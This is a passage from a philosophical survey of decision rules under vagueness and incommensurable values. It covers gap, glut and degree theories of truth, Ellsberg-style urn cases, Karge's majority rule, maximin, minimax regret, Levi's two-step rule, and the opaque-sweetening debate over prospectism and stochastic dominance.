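Whether an indeterminate claim can still give a person advice may also depend on what kind of truth-value the claim has. Williams compares three theories that revise classical logic or its account of truth. An indeterminate claim is neither true nor false on the *gap* theory, both true and false on the *glut* theory, and true to some degree between 0 and 1 on the *degree* theory. Each theory can be modelled with a set of precisifications. The gap theory defines truth as truth on every precisification, the glut theory as truth on at least one, and the degree theory as truth to a degree equal to the share of precisifications on which the claim holds.

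These theories sometimes remove the indeterminacy before the question of what to do arises. Williams illustrates this with a bower bird, which collects blue things. Suppose that the value of an outcome for the bird is the number of blue objects in it, and that it now has N of them and no borderline cases. It can peck to the right, which produces one clearly blue object, or to the left, which produces two borderline-blue ones, or it can leave things as they are. Here are three ways to state how the bird should count:

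- **Rule 1**: count the things that are blue.
- **Rule 2**: count the things of which it is true that they are blue.
- **Rule 3**: add up the degrees to which things are blue.

If every claim is either true or false, the rules all give the same number. Rules 1 and 2 can give different numbers on the gap theory, because anyone who accepts that theory must reject the principle that "it is true that p" holds if and only if p does. Suppose it is neither true that an object is blue nor true that it is not blue. The principle then implies both that the object is not blue and that it is not the case that it is not blue, which is a contradiction.

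| Rule and theory | Value of pecking right | Value of pecking left |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | N + 1 | indeterminate whether N or N + 2 |
| Rule 2 with gaps | N + 1 | N |
| Rule 2 with gluts | N + 1 | N + 2 |
| Rule 3, each new object blue to degree 0.6 | N + 1 | N + 1.2 |
| Rule 3, each new object blue to degree 0.4 | N + 1 | N + 0.8 |

Only rule 1 leaves the bird without a definite answer. The answers the other two rules give depend on the theory of vagueness. For example, a bird that follows rule 2 should peck right if borderline cases are gaps and left if they are gluts.

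The same device would work for a theory of well-being that counted friendships, where a borderline friendship could count fully, partly, or not at all. It doesn't help the donor choose between the charities, because no exchange rate holds between art and shelter and there is no borderline item to count or leave out. Williams accepts that the device does not extend naturally to such trade-offs. He also points out that "permissible" has borderline cases of its own. In one example he borrows, taking a little blood from a person is permissible and taking a great deal is not, but there seems to be no exact amount at which it becomes impermissible.

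### The spoon, the fork and the knife

The three theories must also handle claims about permission that are themselves indeterminate. On the gap theory, it is not true that the donor may choose the arts charity, nor that she may choose the homelessness charity. On the glut theory, both claims are true, and so are their negations. Williams considers two ways to derive advice from such claims. A person might be free to do whatever it is true that she may do, or she might be free to do anything unless it is true that she may not do it.

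| Theory | Free to do what is truly permissible | Free to do what is not truly impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | neither charity | either charity |
| Gluts | either charity | neither charity |

Advising the donor to "do neither" is useless, so a gap theorist should adopt the definition in the last column and a glut theorist the one in the middle column. Both theories then imply that the donor may choose either charity.

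This agreement leads to a problem. Suppose you have promised to bring the bower bird something blue, and you have only a blue plastic spoon and a plastic fork on the border between green and blue. Bringing the spoon would determinately keep the promise, while it is indeterminate whether bringing the fork would. Surely you should bring the spoon. But the claim that you may bring the fork is a gap on one theory and a glut on the other, so both theories, with their preferred definitions, imply that you may bring either. The rejected definitions fail when the choice is between the borderline fork and a red knife, because they forbid both, although you should clearly bring the fork.

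The degree theory gets both cases right. Williams thinks its natural rule is to choose whatever is permissible to the highest degree. Bringing the spoon is permissible to degree 1, bringing the fork to some intermediate degree, and bringing the knife to degree 0. He concludes that the degree theory does best of the three.

The spoon example gives less support to degrees than this suggests, because the extra test that Bradley and Troffaes use for ties gets the same results. The spoon is as good as the fork if the fork counts as blue and better if it doesn't, so the test removes the fork. It also removes the knife when the fork is available, all without measuring how blue the fork is. Williams himself permits both the spoon and the fork, but adds that a good person will bring the spoon, since that is the only reliable way to keep the promise.

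### Picking what is permissible to the highest degree

The degree rule has trouble with options that each beat the other on some precisifications. Suppose there are ten equally important precisifications of "well-being", and one life scores 10 on seven of them and −100 on the other three, while a second life scores 9 on all ten. The first life is permissible to degree 0.7 and the second to degree 0.3. The rule therefore requires the first life, although it is only one point better on seven precisifications and 109 points worse on the other three. E-admissibility permits choosing the first life, which is already a problem, but doesn't require it.

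Williams observes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, which tells people to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, is known to be wrong. In a standard case, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuer should block neither, even though that is certain not to be the best option. If two precisifications replace the two possible locations, blocking the first shaft scores 10 on one and 0 on the other, blocking the second scores 0 and 10, and blocking neither scores 9 on both. Blocking neither isn't best on either precisification, so it is permissible to degree 0. But if every weighted average of the two scoring functions is also admissible, and one counts the weights evenly, blocking neither is best at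 weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and so is permissible to degree 0.8.

A defender could reply that indeterminacy differs from uncertainty, and that scores on different precisifications have no common scale, so nobody can say that losing 109 points on three precisifications outweighs gaining one point on seven. But the degree rule has to measure the share of precisifications that favour each option, and that share can depend on an arbitrary unit. Suppose the weight on happiness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the rest on accomplishment. A scores 10 for happiness and B scores 10 for accomplishment, so each is best on half of the weights. If happiness is measured in units half as large, A scores 20 and is best at every weight above 1/3, which is two-thirds of them. The rule then requires A instead of treating the options as tied, though the two lives are the same as before.

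The rule also conflicts with the small-improvement test. With the original units, A and B are tied at degree 0.5. Suppose A is replaced with A+, which scores 11 and 1. A+ beats B at every weight above 0.45, so A+ is permissible to degree 0.55 and B to degree 0.45. The rule therefore forbids B, and it would do so after any improvement to A, however slight. Williams raises the same objection to treating hard choices as ordinary uncertainty, since an extra penny for one charity would then settle a tie in expected value. He says that someone who applied the degree theory to trade-offs between values would need to check whether its recommendations suit them. They do not suit a donor who is still torn after the extra penny.

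### Ellsberg's urn with two draws

Rinard's definitions apply to combinations of acts as well as single acts, and a combination can be determinately impermissible even if none of the acts in it is. She uses this to answer Elga. His *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* describes two bets that a person should not turn down together, although rules for sets of probabilities often permit turning down each one. Bradley (2019) argues in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that the same feature rules out choices that many people find reasonable.

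His case uses the urn of 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones. Someone will draw a marble, put it back, and draw again. Before either draw, you choose between a bet on red and a bet on blue for the first marble, and then between "not blue" and "not red" for the second. Each winning bet pays 1. Many people choose red and then "not red", because they know that these bets have a 1/3 and a 2/3 chance of winning, while the chances of the other two depend on the unknown number of blue marbles. Economists call this preference for known chances *ambiguity aversion*. Daniel Ellsberg described the original case, with a single draw, in 1961. Later experiments have given different estimates of how common the pattern is.

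| Pair of bets | Expected total if no marble is blue | If 30 are blue | If 60 are blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then not blue | 4/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Red, then not red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, then not blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, then not red | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

Preferring red to blue requires the chance of blue to be below 1/3, and preferring "not red" to "not blue" requires it to be above 1/3, so no single probability function supports both preferences. On Rinard's rule, it is therefore indeterminate whether each choice is permissible on its own, but making both choices, the ambiguity-averse combination, is determinately impermissible.

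The exception is when the chance of blue is exactly 1/3. All four pairs then tie, so a person could choose the ambiguity-averse pair out of indifference. Bradley responds by adding a third choice, between red and a bet on blue with a slightly larger prize. Ambiguity-averse people would presumably still choose red. But that choice requires the chance of blue to be below 1/3, while choosing "not red" earlier requires it to be at least 1/3, so no function permits all three choices.

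Bradley's counterexample also applies to the theories of Sarah Moss and Rohan Sud. On Moss's theory, a person acts on one function from the set at a time and seldom switches, so she cannot regularly choose both ambiguity-averse bets. On Sud's, she avoids any act in a sequence that is best on no function. Both theories, like Rinard's, were designed with Elga's bets in mind, and they forbid the ambiguity-averse pair for the same reason that they handle those bets successfully. E-admissibility avoids the counterexample if applied to each choice separately, but it then permits a person to turn down both of Elga's bets. Maximality permits the ambiguity-averse pair even when the two bets are chosen together as a package, because no other pair does better on every function.

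Mahtani makes a related complaint about preferences. Many apparently rational people say they definitely prefer red to blue and "not red" to "not blue". But if "degree of belief" is vague and preferences follow expected value on each precisification, it is determinately false that they have both preferences.

The same problem arises with lives. Suppose a benefactor is choosing lives for two people, and the good she does is the sum of those lives' scores. She can give the first person either A or a balanced life that scores 5 for happiness and 5 for accomplishment, and the second either B or the same balanced life. Giving the balanced life to both scores 10 on each function. Giving A to the first and the balanced life to the second scores 15 on happiness, and giving the balanced life to the first and B to the second scores 15 on accomplishment. So it is indeterminate whether the balanced life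 is permissible for either person taken alone, but giving it to both is determinately impermissible on the two original functions.

Bradley warns that denying the rationality of ambiguity aversion would be self-defeating for many people who use sets of probabilities, because Ellsberg's case is one of their main reasons for using sets. This warning has less force in the case of value. Someone who adopts a set of value functions on the grounds that "well-being" is vague, or because of the small-improvement test, has not relied on Ellsberg. She can hold that there is nothing to gain from choosing options on which the precisifications agree. But she then has to accept that her theory forbids the benefactor to be even-handed, much as E-admissibility forbids the doctor to give the mediocre treatment.

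Another possible reply that Bradley mentions is to treat bets on separate draws differently from bets on a single event. If the same marble decided both bets, choosing red and "not red" would pay exactly 1 whatever its colour, and so would choosing blue and "not blue". The ambiguity-averse pair would then be no safer than its opposite. With two draws the payoffs differ, but the expected values stay the same. Bradley leaves it to the theories' advocates to explain why the number of draws should matter to a rule that depends only on expected values.

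### Karge's majority rule

Karge (2021), in *A Modified Supervaluationist Framework for Decision-Making*, tries to keep Rinard's success with Elga's bets while avoiding Bradley's counterexample. He thinks it should be indeterminate whether ambiguity-averse choices are permissible, because no single function supports them but apparently rational people make them. He therefore treats the set of functions as a committee, in which each member votes for the option with the highest expected value and abstains if all the options tie. An option that gets more votes than any other is "predominantly permissible", and the others are "predominantly impermissible". If there is no such option, every option is indeterminately permissible.

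In Bradley's case the chance of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Probabilities below 1/3 vote for red and then "not blue", and those above 1/3 vote for blue and then "not red". Each group covers half the range, so the vote is tied and every pair of bets is indeterminately permissible, including the ambiguity-averse pair, which gets no votes. Karge also proves that, under his rule, no range of probabilities leads to turning down both of Elga's bets.

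The solution depends on an exact tie. Suppose the urn contains 61 blue or yellow marbles instead of 60. Members who think that more than 30 are blue now occupy 31/61 of the range, or about 51%, and vote for blue and then "not red", which makes the ambiguity-averse pair predominantly impermissible. With 59 blue or yellow marbles, the majority votes for red and then "not blue", and the pair is again predominantly impermissible. Yet Bradley had remarked that ambiguity aversion seems as reasonable with 89 or 91 marbles in the urn as with 90.

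Ties cause a further problem, because Karge's definition makes every option indeterminately permissible whenever no option wins. If the menu is A, A+ and B, and the only members are the happiness function and the accomplishment function, one votes for A+ and the other for B. The vote is tied, so all three options are indeterminately permissible, including A, even though A+ is better than A on both functions. Rinard's rule, E-admissibility and maximality all forbid A here.

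## Rules that force a single answer

Karge's majority rule counts how many functions favour an option but ignores how strongly. Four other rules use the size of the scores, so they settle most of the choices that maximality and E-admissibility leave open.

- **Averaging** gives each admissible value function *v* a weight *p*(*v*), with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the option with the highest weighted average score, Σ *p*(*v*)*v*(X).
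- **Maximin** chooses the option whose lowest score on any admissible function is highest.
- **Minimax regret** uses shortfalls. The regret of X on *v* is the best available score on *v* minus *v*(X), and the rule chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest.
- **Levi's two steps** discard every option that is not E-admissible, then apply maximin to the rest.

| Life | Happiness | Accomplishment | Average, equal weights | Lowest score | Greatest regret |
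|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Averaging with equal weights ties A and B at 5. Maximin and minimax regret both require C. E-admissibility forbids C because it is best on neither function, so Levi's first step removes it. His second step leaves A and B tied, since each scores 0 at worst. None of the four rules chooses a dominated option, as Schervish and colleagues note for maximin.

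Admitting mixtures of the two functions makes no difference to maximin or minimax regret, because an option's lowest score and its greatest regret always occur on one of the two original functions. It can change the result under Levi's rule. If the compromise life D, which scores 6 and 6, replaces C, the rule leaves A and B tied when only the original functions are admissible. When the mixtures are admissible too, D survives the first step and is chosen at the second. Averaging replaces the set of functions with a single mixture, so anyone who averages with equal weights treats a point of happiness as worth a point of accomplishment.

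In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), Levi explains why he applies E-admissibility first. A person can take a bet that wins 55 if some proposition is true and loses 45 if it is false, take a second bet that wins 55 if it is false and loses 45 if it is true, or decline both. The probability that the proposition is true could be anything from 0 to 1. E-admissibility rules out declining, because at every probability at least one of the bets has an expected value of 5 or more. Maximality nevertheless permits declining, and maximin requires it, because either bet could have an expected value of −45. Levi compares choosing an option that is best at no probability to judging a proposition true after ruling it out.

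However, the verdict of Levi's own rule can change abruptly. If every payoff of the two bets falls by 10, declining becomes best for probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. Levi's two steps then require the person to decline, although they forbade it before. Levi considers it an advantage of E-admissibility that it distinguishes the two versions, which maximality treats alike. But E-admissibility only permits declining in the new version, and the second step turns that permission into a requirement. Williams suggests that the second step could be a demand of rationality, a description of how people cope with having several permitted options, or a test for one particular fault, such as recklessness.

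### Units and zero points

If we measure accomplishment in units half as large, A scores 10 and 0, B scores 0 and 20, and C scores 4 and 8. The averages become 5, 10 and 6, and the greatest regrets become 20, 10 and 12, so averaging and minimax regret both require B. If we instead keep the original units but subtract 10 from every accomplishment score, A scores 10 and −10, B scores 0 and 0, and C scores 4 and −6. B's lowest score is now higher than A's or C's, so maximin and Levi's two steps both require B.

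| Rule | Original scores | Accomplishment doubled | 10 subtracted from accomplishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | A or B | B | A or B |
| Maximin | C | C | B |
| Minimax regret | C | B | C |
| Levi's two steps | A or B | A or B | B |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| Maximality | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C |

Levi's functions are unique only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying one by a positive number or adding a constant gives another function that represents the same ranking of options and gambles. Neither change affects which life has more accomplishment, or whether the gap between two lives is larger than the gap between two others. Maximality and E-admissibility only compare scores within a function, so these changes don't affect their results. The other rules depend on information that the separate rankings do not contain.

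Averaging and minimax regret compare differences. They need a point on one function to be worth as much as a point on the other, but the zero points don't matter, because moving a function's zero adds the same amount to every option's score. Maximin compares levels. To choose C over A, it has to rank A's score for accomplishment below C's scores on both functions, so it depends on the zero points. It also depends on the units, although doubling happened not to change its choice here. For example, if one life scores 10 on the other function and 3 for accomplishment, and a second life scores 4 on both, maximin chooses the second life. If the accomplishment scores are doubled, it chooses the first.

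This problem does not arise in Levi's example, because he assumes that the values of the outcomes are settled and varies only the probabilities. Troffaes likewise assumes a fixed utility scale for all his bets. When the value functions themselves vary, it is not obvious that they share a scale. Someone might argue that they must, because both theories of well-being are meant to measure how well a life goes for the person living it. Both might at least assign zero to a life with no happiness and no accomplishment, which would give maximin a common zero point. A common unit is harder to find, because the clear cases that make a precisification admissible are cases in which one life is plainly better than another. However many of these there are, they do not show how a point of happiness on one theory compares with a point of accomplishment on the other.

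One could instead rescale every function so that the worst life on the menu scores 0 and the best scores 1. Doubling a function would then make no difference, but adding an option that nobody would choose could. Suppose a fourth life scores 1 for happiness and −10 for accomplishment, so that A is determinately better than it. Adding this life stretches the range of accomplishment. After rescaling, A scores 1 and 0.5, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 and 0.7. Averaging and minimax regret now both require A. Rescaling by the best and worst possible lives would avoid this, if each theory allows a best and a worst.

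Minimax regret depends on the menu even without rescaling. If the choice is only between A and C, the greatest regret is 4 for A and 6 for C, so the rule requires A. It requires B over C for the same reason, yet it requires C when all three are available. E-admissibility does the reverse, permitting C in each pair but forbidding it among the three. Unlike minimax regret, E-admissibility at least meets the condition that a permitted option should remain permitted when others are removed.

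Averaging also needs a weight for each precisification, and "equal weights" can mean different things. The donor could not rule out any weight on art from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the arts charity would do 20 units of good for art and the homeless charity would provide 21 units of relief from suffering. If she averages evenly over that range, the arts donation scores 10 and the homeless donation 10.5. But she could also describe the range by how many units of relief a unit of art is worth, which runs from 2/3 to 3/2. Averaging evenly over those numbers gives about 1.08, so the arts donation is worth about 21.7 units of relief and beats the homeless donation, even though each point in the range ranks the two donations as it did before.

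Troffaes rejects averaging for a related reason. In his example of six bets on a coin, which bet comes out best depends on an arbitrary choice of probability.

The advantage of using scores is that large losses count against an option. E-admissibility permits the life that scores 10.1 for happiness and −100 for accomplishment, but all four rules reject it if A and B are available. Averaging, though, lets the function with the largest numbers determine the choice, which would matter a great deal for a powerful optimiser able to produce extreme options. Maximin errs in the opposite direction by preferring C to a life that scores 1,000 for happiness and 3.9 for accomplishment.

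### Averaging as a response to a hidden fact

One argument for averaging also explains what the weights are. *Epistemicists* hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. If so, one of the admissible value functions is the correct one. The weight on each function is the person's degree of belief that it is correct, and the weighted average is an ordinary expected value. Choosing a life for someone would then be a choice under uncertainty, like choosing a treatment before the test results arrive.

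Williams discusses Timothy Williamson's version. Suppose a series of colour patches runs gradually from blue to green, and someone guesses that patch 545 is the last blue one. On Williamson's account she may be right, but she can't know it, because the boundary depends on how the whole community uses the word "blue". If people elsewhere had used it slightly differently, the boundary would have fallen at another patch and her guess would have been false.

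This seems strange, since someone who knows a question has no answer seems to have nothing to look for or hope for. Epistemicists reply that the question does have an answer, and that "no fact of the matter" misdescribes the case.

Even if the epistemicist is right, it doesn't follow that people should average. Williams thinks that a person who is uncertain about facts, such as what a button does, should weigh the possible results by their probability. But he thinks that uncertainty about moral principles, and so about which results are valuable, has no bearing on what she ought to do. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if it has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, it is a borderline case of having the feature, and the alternative is worth 0.8. If the uncertainty is factual and the odds are even, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5 and she should take the alternative. If the uncertainty is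 about value, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and she cannot know which option to choose.

Williams leans towards calling this uncertainty factual, since the person knows the principle and is unsure only whether it applies. He admits that she may also know everything about the outcome except its value, which suggests that it isn't factual, and he finds neither consideration decisive. Doubt about whether well-being is happiness or accomplishment looks more like doubt about a principle than about how to apply one.

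Williams mentions three models of ordinary uncertainty: a definite degree of belief, a suspension of judgment, and a set of degrees of belief. Only the first supports averaging. With a set, we would again have to choose among maximality, E-admissibility and the other rules. An epistemicist with definite degrees of belief still needs a common scale for what is at stake if each theory is correct, because an expected value adds those stakes together.

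### Whether moral words shift their reference

Williams's main objection is specific to moral words. Williamson explains our ignorance of a boundary by saying that small changes in usage would move it. Williams argues, using a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, that no such change would alter what "permissible" refers to. In it, people's use of "permissible" on Earth follows some property to do with the consequences of actions, while on Twin Earth it follows agreement with Kant's categorical imperative. In both places people use the word to praise, to blame and to decide what to do. Visitors from Earth who heard Twin Earthers call different acts permissible would conclude that the two groups disagreed about morality, not that the word had a different meaning on Twin Earth. If so, the two communities refer to the same property despite a drastic difference in usage.

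An epistemicist could answer that large shifts may be impossible while small ones are not. Williams compares this to a stone loose in a hollow that can move by millimetres but not by metres. He replies that the thought experiment is just as convincing if the two communities differ only about borderline cases. On this view, the role of "permissible" in practical reasoning fixes its reference, and that role is the same whether the differences in usage are large or small.

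The argument carries over to "well-being" if two communities, one applying the word to happiness and the other to accomplishment, would take themselves to disagree about how to live well. They probably would, at least if each relied on the word in deciding what to do for its children. Williams attributes a different argument to Constantinescu and Tom Dougherty. It objects to any unknowable moral truth, on the grounds that a reason for a person to act must provide a justification she could come to know, at least by reasoning as well as possible. No amount of reasoning would reveal the hidden boundary that epistemicists posit.

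These objections leave room for averaging on other grounds. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron hold that the future is open. On their view, there may be no fact yet about whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, but ordinary uncertainty about it is still appropriate. Their theory treats indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world and does not require words to shift their reference. Williams considers this the most promising way to treat indeterminacy as uncertainty, though he questions how it differs from epistemicism.

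### A small improvement settles everything

A+ has a higher average score than B (6 against 5), a higher minimum score (1 against 0) and a lower maximum regret (9 against 11). Averaging, maximin and minimax regret therefore all require A+, as do Levi's two steps. Improving A by only a thousandth of a point would have had the same result, so the choice is no longer hard under these rules. Maximality and E-admissibility still permit B.

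In the original charity case, averaging settles the choice even without a sweetener. The arts donation does 20 units of good for art, and the homeless donation does 25 for suffering. With the weights spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, their average scores are 10 and 12.5, so the donor should choose the homeless charity. A sweetener that raises the arts donation's score by one point at every weight does not change this. If it raises the score by more than 2.5 points, she should switch, and at exactly 2.5 the two options tie.

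A defender of averaging can use Levi's distinction between imprecise and indeterminate probability. Someone's judgment is imprecise if she is committed to a single probability but can't say exactly what it is. She must still choose as if she had one definite value in mind, and keep to that value whatever options she faces. The donor could likewise be committed to one exchange rate that she can't identify, which would explain why a small sweetener doesn't end her hesitation. But people who are torn in this way often also judge that either choice is permissible, and Chang holds that a donor torn between the charities may give to either. If there is one correct weighting, this is true only when the two are exactly tied.

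A rule could perhaps use the worst and best scores without forcing an answer every time. In *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2025) propose such a preference for sets of probability functions, which ranks one act above another if and only if the first has a higher expected value in both the worst case and the best case. The preference leaves A and C unranked, since C has the better worst score (4 against 0) and A the better best score (10 against 4). But it still ranks A+ above B, because 1 is greater than 0 and 11 is greater than 10. Because it uses only the two extremes, it ignores the fact that A+ and B get their high scores from different functions.

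Bardier and colleagues show that, under certain regularity conditions, completing such a preference when people must choose anyway means ranking acts by a fixed weighted average of their worst and best cases. In the example about lives, C ranks first if the worst case gets a weight above 0.6, and A and B tie for first if it gets less. Maximin is the special case that puts all the weight on the worst case.

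### Hedging

When people are uncertain about a fact, it often makes sense to choose something that will be tolerable either way. Williams denies that indeterminacy gives them this reason, and his model of choice does not "hedge or aggregate desirability" across precisifications. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy* he argues the same for belief. Suppose a patch of colour in a bag is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline red. If borderline red counts as red, one should be certain the patch is red, and if it doesn't, one should believe this to degree 0.5. A degree of 0.75 averages the two and is wrong on both precisifications.

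Not all the rules in this section favour compromise. For the patient on the borderline between life and death, the excellent treatment scored 10 or −4, the mediocre one 8 or −1, and no treatment 0 either way. Averaging with equal weights recommends the mediocre treatment. Minimax regret does too, because that treatment's greatest regret is only 2. Maximin recommends doing nothing, because either treatment might score below zero, so a doctor who followed it would leave a patient untreated even though the patient is not determinately dead. Levi's first step eliminates the mediocre treatment, and his second then also recommends doing nothing.

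Alpha's investment raises a similar problem. If Omega's prize is worth *R*, investing scores *R* if Alpha is Omega and −100 if he isn't, while refusing scores 10 if he is and −90 if he isn't. Under averaging with equal weights, he should invest if and only if *R* is more than 20, and minimax regret has the same threshold. Under maximin, he should refuse however large the prize, because −90 is better than −100. Levi's two steps also lead to refusal whenever *R* is above 10.

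Williams argues against these policies from the pattern of Alpha's choices across different prizes. He assumes that personal identity is what matters in survival, so a selfish person should consider Omega's welfare if and only if he is Omega. If Alpha always refuses, he treats Omega as someone else, and if he always invests, he treats Omega as himself, though it is supposed to be indeterminate whether he is Omega. A threshold avoids this difficulty, but Williams thinks it makes sense only if indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty or truth comes in degrees. Anyone who rejects both views should accept that Alpha may invest on one occasion and refuse on another, even for the same prize. Williams offers this argument as motivation, not proof, and it depends on a premise about identity that Derek Parfit denied.

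Williams proposes replacing Levi's second step with a random choice among the E-admissible options, with each option's chance equal to the share of precisifications that favour it. If the two original functions are the only precisifications, A and B each have a chance of one half and C has none. This rule requires no common scale, but it requires a way of counting precisifications, which is hard to supply when there are infinitely many. It also makes Alpha's chance of investing the same for every prize above 10, so he would be as likely to turn down a prize worth a million as a prize worth 11.

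## Choosing between gambles over options that are not determinately ranked

So far the person choosing has mostly known which life each option would bring about. Suppose instead that she must take one of two closed boxes on someone's behalf, and a fair coin toss has already determined their contents. If the coin landed heads, the left box contains life A and the right box contains life B+. If it landed tails, the left box contains B and the right contains A+.

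| Box | If heads | If tails | Expected happiness | Expected accomplishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | 5 | 5 |
| Right | B+ (1, 11) | A+ (11, 1) | 6 | 6 |

The right box's expected value is one point higher on the happiness function, on the accomplishment function and on every average of the two. But however the coin landed, the life in the right box is not determinately better than the life in the left box, because each life scores higher on one function. If the boxes were open, she could take either under both maximality and E-admissibility.

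Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, described the pattern of preferences behind this puzzle, which philosophers call *opaque sweetening*. The sweetening in the right box is too small to settle the choice when the boxes are open, but philosophers disagree about whether it settles the choice when they are closed and opaque.

### Judging a box by its prospects or state by state

Hare cautiously favours a rule called *prospectism*. As Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) explains it, the rule considers every complete ranking that agrees with the person's preferences wherever she has any. Each ranking has its own utility function, and she should prefer one gamble to another if and only if its expected utility is higher on all of them. Only a gamble's possible outcomes and their probabilities, called its *prospects*, matter, so it makes no difference which side of the coin goes with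 which life. This is close to scoring gambles by their expected value on each precisification, but Hare's set contains every way of completing the ranking, and a set of precisifications may leave some out.

Prospectism implies *unanimity*, the principle that a person must choose an option if every precisification requires it. So do almost all the rules in the earlier sections, provided they score a gamble by its expected value on each function. Maximality and E-admissibility forbid the left box, and on Rinard's view taking it is determinately impermissible. Averaging, maximin, minimax regret and Levi's two steps choose the right box, and every member of Karge's committee votes for it. Someone who likes maximality but wants to permit the left box would have to compare what the boxes contain for each outcome of the coin toss, instead of scoring each box as a whole.

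*Stochastic dominance* also favors the right box, without using any scores. One gamble stochastically dominates another if we can match their equally likely outcomes, splitting them into smaller parts where necessary, so that the first gamble's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. Here we can match A with A+ and B with B+, and the right box has the better outcome in both pairs. The principle called Stochastic Dominance requires a person to prefer the dominating gamble. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, takes this definition of dominance from Jeffrey Russell, who argues that the usual one goes wrong when some outcomes are unranked.

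Critics of prospectism think it is illegitimate to match what the left box holds on heads with what the right box holds on tails when some outcomes are unranked. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call an action *competitive* if there is no state of the world in which its outcome is worse than an alternative's. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits every competitive action, but they apply it only where the choice doesn't affect how likely each state is. Without this restriction, someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that she will either die or survive, and that in both cases she would rather have avoided an uncomfortable shelter. The restriction is met here because the coin has already landed. Both boxes are competitive, so the principle permits taking either.

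Schoenfield defends a similar constraint, which she calls LINK because it links facts about expected value to what a person knows about value. Under LINK, someone who is certain that an option would bring no improvement in value is not required to choose it. Schoenfield objects that a theory that requires choosing the right box makes demands that go beyond "what we actually care about: the achievement of value".

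### What a fully informed person would prefer

Hare presents an argument that choosing the left box is permissible, although he does not accept its conclusion. If the person choosing knew how the coin had landed, she would not prefer the life in the right box, and she already knows this. It seems permissible to defer to a version of oneself with the same values and more information. So it seems permissible for her not to prefer the right box now.

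Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that this kind of deference also leads to false conclusions. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Someone who doesn't know how the coin landed should be indifferent between them, even though a fully informed person would not be, because she would know which one yields A+. Restricting deference to attitudes that bear on what a person ought to choose does not solve the problem. Someone who may bet on heads, bet on tails or decline both bets knows that her informed self would prefer one of the bets to declining. It can still be right to decline, just as the rescuer of the miners should block neither shaft. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that a defender of the left box needs a special reason to defer about *not preferring* an option.

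The argument faces a further problem if betterness is vague, as Broome holds. If happiness has a weight of *w* and accomplishment a weight of 1 − *w*, the right box holds the better life on heads when *w* is below 0.55 and on tails when *w* is above 0.45. So for every weight, the right box holds the better life on at least one side of the coin, though it is not determinately better on either side. Its gain on one side also always exceeds its loss on the other by two points. A person who accepts Broome's account is therefore certain only that the right box brings no *determinate* improvement, which is not enough for LINK to apply. Someone who accepts Raz's account, on which it is simply false that B+ is better than A, can say that the right box is certain to bring no improvement.

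Schoenfield's objection relies on the thought that rules for gambles should serve our preferences about final outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson accept this and ask what it implies. One proposal is to count a state as neutral if neither gamble's outcome is preferred there, and to let the remaining states decide. This leads to a cycle. Suppose three states are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
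|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble has a better outcome than the second in state 1, and their outcomes are unranked in the other two states. Likewise, the second has a better outcome than the third in one state, and the third has a better outcome than the first in one state, with the other outcomes unranked. But all three gambles offer an equal chance of each of the same three lives.

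The cycle also refutes a principle that Bales and colleagues use to motivate Competitiveness. They compare an option that gives A+ in both of two states with one that gives A in the first and B in the second. They find it intuitive that one must take the first option, but the ordinary dominance principle doesn't require this, because A+ and B are unranked. They explain the intuition with a stronger principle, that people must choose a competitive action whenever some actions are competitive and others are not. Applied to pairs of gambles from the table, that principle requires the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. The cycle doesn't refute Competitiveness, which only grants permissions, but it does remove this support for it. The intuition about the example is also open to doubt. Stochastic dominance doesn't require the first option, because A+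 is not at least as good as B. Prospectism doesn't require it either. With the lives used here, A+ for certain scores 11 and 1, while an even chance of A or B scores 5 on both functions, so the gamble scores higher on the accomplishment function.

Francis and Gustafsson propose instead that anything in favour of a gamble must come from considerations that favour its outcomes, such as pay and fulfilment in a choice of careers. For the boxes, the considerations are happiness and accomplishment. On heads, the right box offers 9 points less happiness and 11 more accomplishment than the left. On tails, it offers 11 more happiness and 9 less accomplishment. Averaged over heads and tails, it offers one point more of each. So concern for outcomes favours the right box, even though its outcome is not better overall on either heads or tails.

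Schoenfield accuses people who insist on the right box of an "expected-value fetish". In a reply that Lederman reports and accepts, Ralf Bader points out that stochastic dominance alone requires choosing the right box. A person who simply prefers better chances of better lives can therefore insist on it without caring about expected value.

### A gamble that is never worse and probably better

In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody agrees that the usual argument for permitting the left box is weak. The fact that neither box is ever worse than the other gives no more reason to take the left box than the right. But he thinks prospectism also violates a weaker principle that is harder to reject.

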